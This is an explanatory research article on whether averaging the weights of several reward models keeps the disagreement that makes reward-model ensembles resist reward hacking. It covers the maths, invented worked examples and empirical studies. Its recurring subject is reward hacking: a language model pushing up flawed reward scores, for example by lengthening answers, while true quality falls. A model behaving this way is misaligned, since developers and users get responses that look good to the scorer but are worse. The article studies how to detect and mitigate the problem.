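# Does averaging the weights of reward models preserve the disagreement that makes reward ensembles robust?

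## Reward models, ensembles and weight averaging

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response a single score, meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers use reward models to train chatbots by adjusting the language model until its responses score highly. But the scores are only estimates, and a language model trained too hard to raise them tends to produce bad responses that score well. One common defense is to train several reward models on the same data and distrust a response when their scores differ. This takes more computation because every model has to score every response. Averaging the models' parameters to make a single model takes less, but that model returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to check, and it is unclear how much of the protection remains.

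### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses. Second, they ask annotators which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model on the choices. They use comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Third, they optimize the language model against the reward model. Some developers replace the human annotators with another AI model.

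The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer called a head, which outputs one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

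P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one point about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average over all the pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the model ranks it correctly by two points, and about 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, which causes problems when there is more than one reward model.

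### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

In this literature the language model under optimization is called the policy. The simplest way to optimize it leaves its parameters alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Larger n means harder optimization, and researchers usually express how hard as a KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become.) For best-of-n the usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

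KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. At that n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the initial policy of about 8.4 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL, though many papers treat it as exact. In its counterexample, a policy has only two possible responses, each equally likely, so the true KL can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true KL when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as one would expect with long free-form text.

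Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely in many small steps. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

with β setting the strength of the penalty. The two methods use up KL at very different rates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL of 8 in one experiment is not comparable with a KL of 8 in the other.

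### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called overoptimization, happens when the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Measuring it directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

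The gold reward climbed at first and then came down. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL, a simple curve fitted it well:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

β is a fitted constant here, not the penalty strength above. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point more optimization makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it on a run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Recent work, such as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still treats the hill-shaped curve as the standard picture of the problem.

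Part of the explanation is selection. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score partly means choosing a large positive error. In the simple cases that Gao and colleagues worked out, this makes true quality rise less than the score but never makes it fall. They expect the actual decline to come mostly from optimization moving the policy toward responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is always good, and the policy will produce longer and longer answers, well past the length at which the rule stops being true. Training did not correct the rule because the comparisons contained no such answers.

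The process can also reinforce itself. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced weight averaging for reward models, points out that reward models can give more extreme scores on unfamiliar inputs, which draws the policy further in the same direction.

### Explicit ensembles

Training data doesn't determine how a reward model should score responses far from that data, so models trained on the same data may extrapolate differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with almost identical performance on held-out data scored the outputs of an optimized policy differently. An explicit ensemble uses these differences by keeping several reward models separate and having each one score every response. The spread of their scores for a response is their disagreement.

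Disagreement within an ensemble can only expose errors that some members make and others do not. If every member has learned to overrate long answers, their scores agree and disagreement does not reveal the error.

Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from five reward models, trained on identical data with different random seeds. The seed determined the initial values of the head and the order in which the model saw the data. With M members and r₁ to r_M as their scores for one response, they compared these ways of arriving at a single reward:

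- Mean (prediction averaging): R_mean = (1/M) Σ rᵢ
- Minimum: R_min = the lowest of the rᵢ
- Mean minus a variance penalty: R_mean − λ × (1/M) Σ (rᵢ − R_mean)²

The minimum and the penalized mean are forms of conservative aggregation, because they lower the reward where members disagree. The mean does not do this. It dilutes one member's mistake but still passes part of it on to the policy. An invented example with three members, and λ at 0.5, shows the difference:

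| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Model 1 scores response B very highly and the others do not. The mean still selects B, while both conservative rules select A. Coste and colleagues note that using the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response. However, a single member that scores a good response too low can cause it to be rejected. The variance penalty is more adjustable, but it requires choosing λ. Eisenstein and colleagues use a close variant that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

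### Why the scores need a common zero

All of this assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing from one model as from another, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any constant C(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt, to a model's scores for every response to prompt x therefore changes neither the loss nor the model's ranking of those responses.

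This is mostly harmless for one reward model, but it can ruin the disagreement signal in an ensemble. In the example above, adding 10 to both of Model 3's scores doesn't change that model's preferences. But the variance for response A, on which the members had nearly agreed, rises from under 0.01 to about 22.9, while the variance for response B rises from about 3.9 to 15.5. Response A now appears more contested than B, and the penalized mean switches to B. The minimum still selects A here, but Model 3's scores are now too high to affect it, even when they are low for that model. The constant cannot change the mean's ranking, because it raises the means of both responses by the same amount.

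Unless reward models' scores are centered, a large measured disagreement between them may only be a difference in arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues center the scores during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores after training so that the starting policy's average score is zero, which removes an overall offset but not one that varies between prompts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, also uses the training penalty and describes centering as a crucial step that practitioners often miss.

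### Weight averaging

Weight averaging combines the models one step earlier. If φ₁ to φ_M are the parameters (weights) of M reward models, prediction averaging and weight averaging compute different things:

- Prediction averaging: (1/M) Σ r(x, y; φᵢ)
- Weight averaging: r(x, y; (1/M) Σ φᵢ)

An ensemble runs M models and averages their outputs. Weight averaging takes the average of each parameter across the models and runs the single resulting model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) popularized this method, mainly for image classifiers, and called the result a model soup, also known as a merged model. Ramé and colleagues start all their reward models from the same pretrained language model and the same already trained head, fine-tune each with a different data order and slightly different settings, and average the final parameters.

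It is a little surprising that weight averaging works at all. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two good networks may produce a useless one. One reason is that the order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders. Averaging those networks would blend unrelated units.

Weight averaging therefore depends on linear mode connectivity, which means that models on the straight line between two trained models perform about as well as those two do. The usual test is whether error rises along the line, forming a barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the barrier's height as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints, and in practice count anything below two percentage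 points as no barrier. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, varying only the order and random alteration of the training images. For all but the smallest network, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. When the two copies shared the early part of training and then trained separately, the barrier disappeared. The shared part could be as short as 3% of training for a small network, and was about 20% for a large one.

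Pretraining provides that shared early part. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even when those models started from identical random weights. Fine-tuning moves the parameters a fairly short distance, and the models stay in one low-error region, or basin. The alternative to shared pretraining is to rearrange one network's hidden units to match the other's before averaging, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes.

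Fine-tuning reward models from the same pretrained model does not guarantee that they can be merged successfully. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate loss basins and generalize differently to unfamiliar text. Anyone merging reward models has to check that the merged model still works.

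The requirement matters a good deal for reward hacking, because the models that are easiest to merge disagree less to begin with. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining disagree less than those with separate pretraining. An explicit ensemble can mix models with different architectures and pretraining, which simple weight averaging cannot do.

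### What each option costs to run

Merging saves nothing in training, because the M models have to exist before anyone can average them. The savings come afterward.

| | One reward model | Explicit ensemble of M | Merged model from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | M | M |
| Models in memory when scoring | 1 | M | 1 |
| Model runs per response | 1 | M | 1 |
| Scores available per response | 1 | M | 1 |

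Using several separate reward models can greatly increase storage and computation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, take up roughly 90 GB, compared with 9.34 GB for ten heads that share one copy of the underlying model. The largest best-of-n test in Coste and colleagues' work uses 1,000 prompts with 12,500 responses each, or 12.5 million responses in total. An ensemble of five has to produce 62.5 million scores for these responses, while a merged model would produce 12.5 million.

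### Three separate questions

The difficulty is in the last row of the table, which raises several questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether disagreement can be measured from a merged model. Ramé and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because an ensemble's disagreement can be included in the reward, while a merged model gives only one score, from which disagreement can't be computed. That score may still carry some trace of the disagreement, for instance by moving closer to neutral where the original models would have disagreed.

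The only way to find out whether a merged model replaces the protective effect of disagreement is to optimize a policy against it and measure the true quality. A merged model provides no measure of disagreement, but it might still resist reward hacking if averaging the parameters shrinks run-specific errors before the policy can exploit them. The mean of an explicit ensemble also discards the spread, so a merged model that beats the mean may still do worse than the minimum or the variance penalty.

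Another question is whether the disagreement signal can be recovered in some other way, with much less compute than running M full models. The original models are still available after averaging, and other methods, such as the shared-backbone heads above, produce several scores with less compute. A recovered signal is useful only if it still identifies the responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

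## What averaging the weights does to disagreement in theory

When reward models are close together in parameter space, averaging their weights gives nearly the same score as averaging their predictions. A merged model can therefore stand in for the mean of an ensemble's scores, but merging loses the information needed to calculate how much the members' scores differ. A separate argument, based on a simplified two-layer network, suggests that merging can shrink errors that only a few members make, and shrink them more than averaging predictions does.

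### Why the merged score is close to the mean

Let φ̄ be the average of the M members' parameters, and let δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ be member i's deviation from it. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Expanding the score of one response around φ̄ gives, for each member,

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + gᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

Here r(φ̄) is the merged model's score. The gradient g lists how fast the score changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Now average both sides over the members. The deviations sum to zero by construction, so the gradient terms cancel, which leaves

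mean score ≈ merged score + ½ × (average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ)

The leftover term is second-order, so halving every deviation cuts it to a quarter. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) proves this as a lemma for neural networks in general and shows that the merged model's loss matches the ensemble's to the same order. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) extends the lemma to merges that weight the members unequally.

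Averaging the weights gives exactly the same score as averaging the predictions if the members differ only in their final linear layer. This holds however far apart their weights are, because the score is a linear function of the parameters that differ.

Otherwise the gap between the merged network and the ensemble can be fairly large. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) measured this gap for an image classifier, using networks saved at successive points of one training run. The class probabilities of successive networks differed by 0.126 on average, while those of the merged network and the ensemble differed by 0.079. The second difference is smaller, as the expansion predicts, but still almost two-thirds of the first.

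### What happens to the spread

By the same expansion, member i's score differs from the mean by about gᵀδᵢ. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the variance:

disagreement ≈ gᵀCg, where C = (1/M) Σ δᵢδᵢᵀ

C is the covariance matrix of the members' weights, which describes how much each parameter varies across the members and which parameters vary together. Disagreement about a response is large when the members differ in parameters that strongly affect its score.

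A developer can still compute the gradient g for any response with one backward pass through the merged model, but cannot recover C from that model alone. Two members at φ̄ + δ and φ̄ − δ have the same average whatever δ is, so two nearly identical reward models and two that disagree sharply can merge into the same network. To compute gᵀCg later, the developer has to store C, or an approximation to it, before discarding the members, as some methods do.

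The merged score could still happen to be lower where the members disagree, which would protect a policy in much the same way as an explicit penalty. To compare the two:

- Merged score ≈ mean − ½ × (average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ)
- Mean minus a variance penalty ≈ mean − λ × gᵀCg

The variance penalty never raises a score, but the curvature term can have either sign, so the merged score may lie above or below the mean on a response that divides the members. Merging resembles a penalty only if the score curves upward in the directions where the members differ, which the lemma doesn't guarantee. As the members' weights move closer to their average, the standard deviation of the scores shrinks in proportion to the distance, while the gap between the merged score and the mean shrinks with its square. Members with fairly similar weights can therefore disagree noticeably while the merged score is almost identical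 to the mean.

### When the expansion fails

All of this requires small deviations. Wortsman and colleagues derived a related approximation for the loss of two merged models and tested it on fine-tuned image classifiers. The approximation tracked the true difference in loss between the merged model and the ensemble well, except at the highest learning rate, where fine-tuning had moved the models far from their starting point. Error barriers between models also appeared mainly at high learning rates.

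Their formula is informative about disagreement as well. Applied to the Bradley-Terry loss, with two reward models and equal weights, it becomes

merged loss − ensemble loss ≈ ⅛ × (average of q(1 − q)D² − K)

For each pair of responses, q is the merged model's probability that the preferred response wins, and D is the difference between the two models' score gaps. K is the curvature of the merged loss along the line between the models. The D² term makes merging worse relative to prediction averaging, especially on pairs where the merged model is undecided, while K makes it better. If the scores change linearly along the line, the two terms are equal and cancel, so disagreement alone does not make merging worse. The merged model does worse than prediction averaging when the scores bend along the line in a way that makes K smaller than the D² term, and better when the bending makes K larger.

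This creates a trade-off. An ensemble reduces more error when its members are diverse, but diverse members tend to have weights that are further apart, where the approximation is worse. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues handle this by starting every run from the same weights and varying the training settings only mildly. They require the models to be linearly connected but not necessarily close, and find that the merged model still behaves much like the ensemble.

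H differs for every response, and the lemma does not limit its size. This is a further concern for reward hacking because tests of linear mode connectivity measure average accuracy on a fixed dataset, while an optimized policy moves toward responses with unusually high scores. The merged score could be close to the mean on nearly all of the test data and still be far from it on the responses the policy finds.

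### Features that only some members learn

The Taylor argument treats merging as an approximation to the mean. Ramé and colleagues wanted to explain a difference between them, namely that merged reward models memorize fewer wrong training labels. They adapted a simplified network from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. It rests on strong assumptions:

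- The task is to classify an input as y = +1 or y = −1.
- The input is a list of separate features. Feature j appears as a vector xⱼ, equal to y·zⱼ plus a little noise, and the vectors zⱼ are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), so that features never overlap.
- The network's first layer, the featurizer, either uses a feature completely or ignores it. A switch fⱼ is 1 or 0, and a training run turns it on with probability pⱼ.
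- The second layer, the classifier ω, is the best linear fit to the features that the featurizer selected. With unlimited training data, this is ω = Σ fⱼzⱼ.
- The number of models is infinite, so that averages over models equal expected values.

One model scores an input as the product of ω and Σ fⱼxⱼ. Because the features are orthogonal, every product of two different features vanishes, which leaves

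one model: y Σ fⱼ² |zⱼ|² = y Σ fⱼ |zⱼ|²

since 0 and 1 are their own squares. Averaging the predictions of many models replaces each switch with its average:

prediction averaging: y Σ pⱼ |zⱼ|²

Weight averaging takes the average of each layer separately and only then multiplies them. The averaged featurizer passes feature j at strength pⱼ, and the averaged classifier weights it by pⱼ again:

weight averaging: y Σ pⱼ² |zⱼ|²

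A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods. A feature that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its weight in the mean and 4% in the merged model. Ramé and colleagues argue that with L layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs would keep p^L of its weight in the merged model. With three layers, the same feature would keep 0.8%.

Both formulas are also exact for any finite number of models if p is the share of those models that use a feature. With two models, a shared feature counts twice as much as an unshared one under prediction averaging and four times as much after merging, as Lin and colleagues found.

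Whether this helps depends on which features the members share. Lin and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which predict the right answer everywhere, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the training data. They simulated pairs of models under a severe shift, in which each spurious feature had a 90% chance of losing its connection to the answer. When the two models shared no features, averaging their weights and averaging their predictions both reached 97.4% accuracy. In another simulation, each model used five invariant and 20 spurious features, of which the two shared four invariant and one spurious. Weight averaging then reached 99.9% and prediction averaging 98.9%.

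The second case is set up to favor merging. Lin and colleagues offer the conjecture that it is common in practice, because there are many spurious features for runs to learn and relatively few invariant ones. The case is also least reassuring for the errors that matter most in reward hacking. Many reward models may learn the same spurious feature, such as response length, and merging does little to a feature with p near 1.

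There is also reason to doubt that real networks follow p². Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights and obtain these parts:

- the pretrained network's own output
- a linear part, which adds up the effects of changing each layer on its own
- a bilinear part, which multiplies the changes in the two layers together

Weight averaging and prediction averaging agree exactly on the pretrained output and the linear part. Apart from a small error term, they differ only on the bilinear part, which is the only part the feature model includes. So an error gets weight p² only to the extent that a run learned it by changing both layers together. Suppose the pretrained network already represents the length of a response, and one run learns to overrate length just by adjusting its final layer. Merging then gives that error weight p, the same as averaging the predictions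 would. The p^L version, for L layers, is even harder to take literally. With 20 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 12% of its weight, yet deep merged networks generally stay accurate.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they follow the two-layer feature model. Five reward models all reward real quality, and one of them also rewards a spurious feature of strength s. Response A has quality 1 and lacks the spurious feature. Response B has quality 0.4 and contains it. All five models give A a score of 1, so A scores 1 under every method. For B, four models give 0.4 and the fifth gives 0.4 + s:

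| Method | Score of B | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 + 0.2s | 0.80 | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Merged | 0.4 + 0.04s | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.4 + 0.2s − 0.08s² | 0.48 | −0.60 | −27.60 |

The mean ranks B first once s exceeds 3, and the merged model does so once s exceeds 15. The minimum never ranks B first. Neither does the penalized mean, because its score for B peaks at 0.525, when s is 1.25.

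Merging therefore helps a lot here, but the merged model's score for B still rises with s, so a policy that can keep strengthening the spurious feature will eventually be rewarded for it. In this example, the merged score equals the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. An explicit penalty of more than 0.5 standard deviations would make B's score fall as s grows, but a developer cannot increase the penalty that merging applies.

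The result changes as more members reward the spurious feature. This table gives the values of s at which each method wrongly prefers B:

| Models that reward the feature | Mean | Merged | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | above 3 | above 15 | never | never |
| 4 of 5 | above 0.75 | above 0.94 | never | about 0.82 to 9.2 |
| 5 of 5 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 |

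When four of the five models make the error, merging is barely better than the mean, while the minimum still blocks the error because one model disagrees. When all five make it, no model disagrees and p² is 1, so every method fails.

The same mechanism can suppress a correct judgment. Suppose response A has a subtle merit worth 1, which only one of the five models has learned to reward, and response B has an obvious merit worth 0.15, which all five reward. The mean gives A 0.2 and correctly ranks it above B. The merged model gives A 0.04, the minimum gives it 0, and the penalized mean gives it 0.12, so all three rank B higher. None of the four methods can determine whether a reward that only one model gives is correct.

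### The gap between the mean and the merged score

In the feature model, the members' mean score exceeds the merged score by p(1 − p)s, and the variance of the members' scores is p(1 − p)s². Both are zero when no members or all members reward the feature, and for a given s both are largest when the members split evenly, so the gap between the mean and merged scores is also a sign of disagreement.

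The gap has little practical use. Computing it means running the merged model as well as every member to get the mean, when the members' scores alone are enough to calculate the variance. The gap can also miss disagreement. If one member adds s to a response's score for one feature and another subtracts s for a different feature, their contributions to the gap cancel, although the members disagree.

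The approximation gᵀCg is also inaccurate in this example. When one model in five rewards the feature, the true variance is 0.16s², but gᵀCg gives about 0.026s², roughly a sixth of that. Merging has weakened the feature in both layers, so the merged model's gradient for it is small. The members here are far apart because their switches are either fully on or fully off. The approximation would be much better if the deviations were small. But for a feature that few members learn, gᵀCg could badly underestimate the disagreement even if C had been stored.

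### Correlated members

Averaging only removes error that differs between members. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a merged model into

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + a remainder that grows with the distance between members

Bias is the error of the average training run. Variance measures how much individual runs vary around that average, and covariance measures how much two runs vary together. These three terms are the same as for the mean of an explicit ensemble, and merging adds the remainder. Adding members shrinks the variance term but doesn't change the bias, and it cannot bring the total below bias² plus the covariance. Weight averaging failed for this reason on ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images whose colors match the labels in training but not in testing.

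A simpler version makes the limit easier to see. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², any two members' errors have correlation ρ, and the scores share a common zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give these formulas:

- Variance of the mean's error: σ² × (1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M)
- Expected disagreement: σ² × (1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

The two add up to σ². Each member's error variance splits into a part that survives averaging and a part that shows up as disagreement. As fractions of σ²:

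| Correlation ρ | Error left in the mean, 5 members | Disagreement, 5 members | Error left in the mean, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

When the members' errors are highly correlated, the mean of their rewards keeps most of the error, and the members hardly disagree about it. A merged model has the same problem to the extent that it approximates the mean. In the feature model, it can do better than the mean on errors that few members make, but not on errors that all of them make.

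Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound for best-of-n sampling. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score. For n = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ with one model and 2.9σ with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, where σ is the standard deviation of each model's error. Adding more models with that correlation could lower the bound only to 2.6σ, whereas five independent models would lower it to 1.7σ. The bound may not hold in reinforcement learning, because the policy can move to responses on which the errors are larger.

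In practice, evaluators' errors may be highly correlated. When Afrin and Shihab averaged four learned evaluators, the error variance fell about as much as it would from averaging 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which averaging any number of evaluators can do no better than averaging 1.8 independent ones. This estimate may be too high, because they measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks like an error that all the evaluators share. On the other hand, the shared pretraining that merging relies on tends to raise the correlation.

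Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, apply the same formula to the parameters of merged language models and conclude that the benefit of adding models must level off. In one test, accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 64.5% with two models to 71.1% with six, then fell to 69.9% with ten. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, since the researchers merged models with different specialties and used more elaborate methods than a plain average.

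More optimistic results depend on what the average converges to. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate of convergence for an ensemble of reward models drawn from a distribution, such as the distribution of possible training runs. It also proves that if a reward model is close enough to the gold reward on the starting policy's responses, improvements in its score carry over to the gold reward. But the average of independent runs converges to the average run, so if every run overrates length, the average does too. Ramé and colleagues make the same point about merging, saying that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the merged model probably will too.

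The members' scores cannot reveal such an error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount h to the true quality of a response and subtracting h from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Five models that agree on a high score may all be right or all be wrong by the same amount, and only outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or a checkable answer, can show which.

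## How well disagreement marks a reward model's errors

Losing disagreement matters only if disagreement shows where a reward model is wrong. Researchers have checked this on fixed sets of responses, without optimizing a policy. Reward models do make more mistakes where they disagree, but the link is moderate at best, and the models also agree on many wrong answers.

### Limited data and divided labels

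A reward model's prediction of which of two responses people prefer can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar comparisons. It can also be uncertain because people disagree with each other or label carelessly, so that even a perfect model could only predict, say, a 60% majority. More data reduces the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric.

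*RewardUQ* gives a standard formula for separating the two. Suppose the M members of an ensemble give probabilities p₁ to p_M that an annotator prefers one response to another, with mean p̄. The formula then becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/M) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. On the right, the variance of the members' probabilities stands for limited data, and the remaining term stands for label noise. Here are two invented cases with five members:

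| Members' probabilities | Mean | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.128 | 0.122 |

A merged model that gave 50% for both pairs would still flag them as close calls, but it would not show which of them was uncertain because of limited data.

In practice, the separation is less clean than the formula suggests, because label noise also affects disagreement when data is limited. Suppose each member estimates p, the share of people who prefer a response, from its own n labels. The variance of these estimates is p(1 − p)/n. With ten labels per member, the variance is 0.025 when opinion is evenly split and about 0.005 when it is split 95 to 5, so it is about five times as large for the evenly split pair. Members that all train on the same labels, like those of Coste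 and colleagues, may instead learn the same mistake from a mislabeled pair and therefore show no disagreement.

It also matters whether the variance is measured on scores or on probabilities. If five members score one response above another by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, the variance of these gaps is 2 and the variance of the corresponding probabilities is about 0.08. If the gaps are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their variance is still 2, but all the probabilities are above 98% and their variance is only about 0.00004. Scores can therefore vary widely even when every member prefers the same response.

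Some methods make the spread represent divided opinion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits an ensemble of eight reward models to the fraction of annotators who chose each response. If 70% chose one response, a single model that always picks a side has a squared error of at least 0.09, which a suitable mix of models can avoid. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains one model to predict both a mean and a standard deviation, using comparisons that several people labeled. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), one model produces a distribution of scores, which has several peaks more often when human raters are split. A wide spread from any of these methods indicates a controversial response, which the reward model may have scored accurately.

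### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement could help developers decide which comparisons to label. They used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They started each ensemble member as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. To make the members differ more, they randomly chose, for each member, whether to count each comparison twice or leave it out, with a 50% chance of either.

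An ensemble of 417-million-parameter models then chose 4,096 comparisons to train on, each from 16 random candidates. Picking the candidate with the highest variance between members' probabilities was not significantly better than picking at random, and neither was picking the one with a probability closest to 50%.

This might have happened because all the comparisons were about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving also directly measured how disagreement related to error. They trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated it as an oracle, and drew new labels from its probabilities, so they knew exactly how noisy the label was for every comparison. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data and measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted probabilities and the oracle's.

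The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even at that peak, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in how the errors rank. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated on the human labels, closely matching how often the ensemble was right. The total uncertainty was therefore fairly reliable, but the part attributed to limited data was not.

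The correlation of 0.36 is low, though 1 is not a realistic target because members that disagree can still average out to the right answer. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model. They proposed training several pretrained models instead, but did not test this. They also cautioned that they had studied only one task, on which random selection might be unusually hard to beat.

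### Better results since then

Disagreement has since proved useful for choosing what to label. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with several heads on one shared language model to judge each step of a solution to a math problem. They obtained labels only where the average prediction was below 95% confidence or the heads' standard deviation exceeded 0.005. With half the labels, the model performed as well as one trained on all 100,000 solutions, and it scored 3.3 percentage points higher than one trained on the same number of randomly selected labels.

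Each criterion alone did worse than the two combined, so disagreement added information that the average prediction did not provide. This matters for merging because a merged model still gives a prediction but may lose the disagreement. Adding heads improved results up to about 32 heads.

The shared pretrained model did not prevent any of this, so it cannot fully explain the earlier failure. But Duan and colleagues also changed much else. Their model had 7 billion parameters, a strong reasoning model supplied the labels, and the correctness of a step in a proof or calculation is usually less a matter of taste than the quality of a summary.

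Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. They trained five preference models, each on different prompts, and tested them on 37,614 pairs of responses to new prompts, using a language model as the oracle. A preference model takes two responses together and gives the probability that one is better, so its output lacks the arbitrary constants in reward-model scores.

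| Pairs, by variance of the five probabilities | Share the ensemble got wrong |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 8.0% |
| All pairs | 24.3% |
| Highest tenth | 40.6% |

Accuracy fell from each tenth to the next. The highest tenth nevertheless contained only about 17% of all the errors, so a developer who checked only those pairs would miss most of them. A randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

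This pattern may come partly from close calls, because probabilities vary most easily near 50%, where mistakes are also most likely. A merged model's single probability could therefore identify some of the same pairs. The result may also be better than a typical reward ensemble would achieve, because training members on different prompts tends to make them disagree more than changing only the random seed does.

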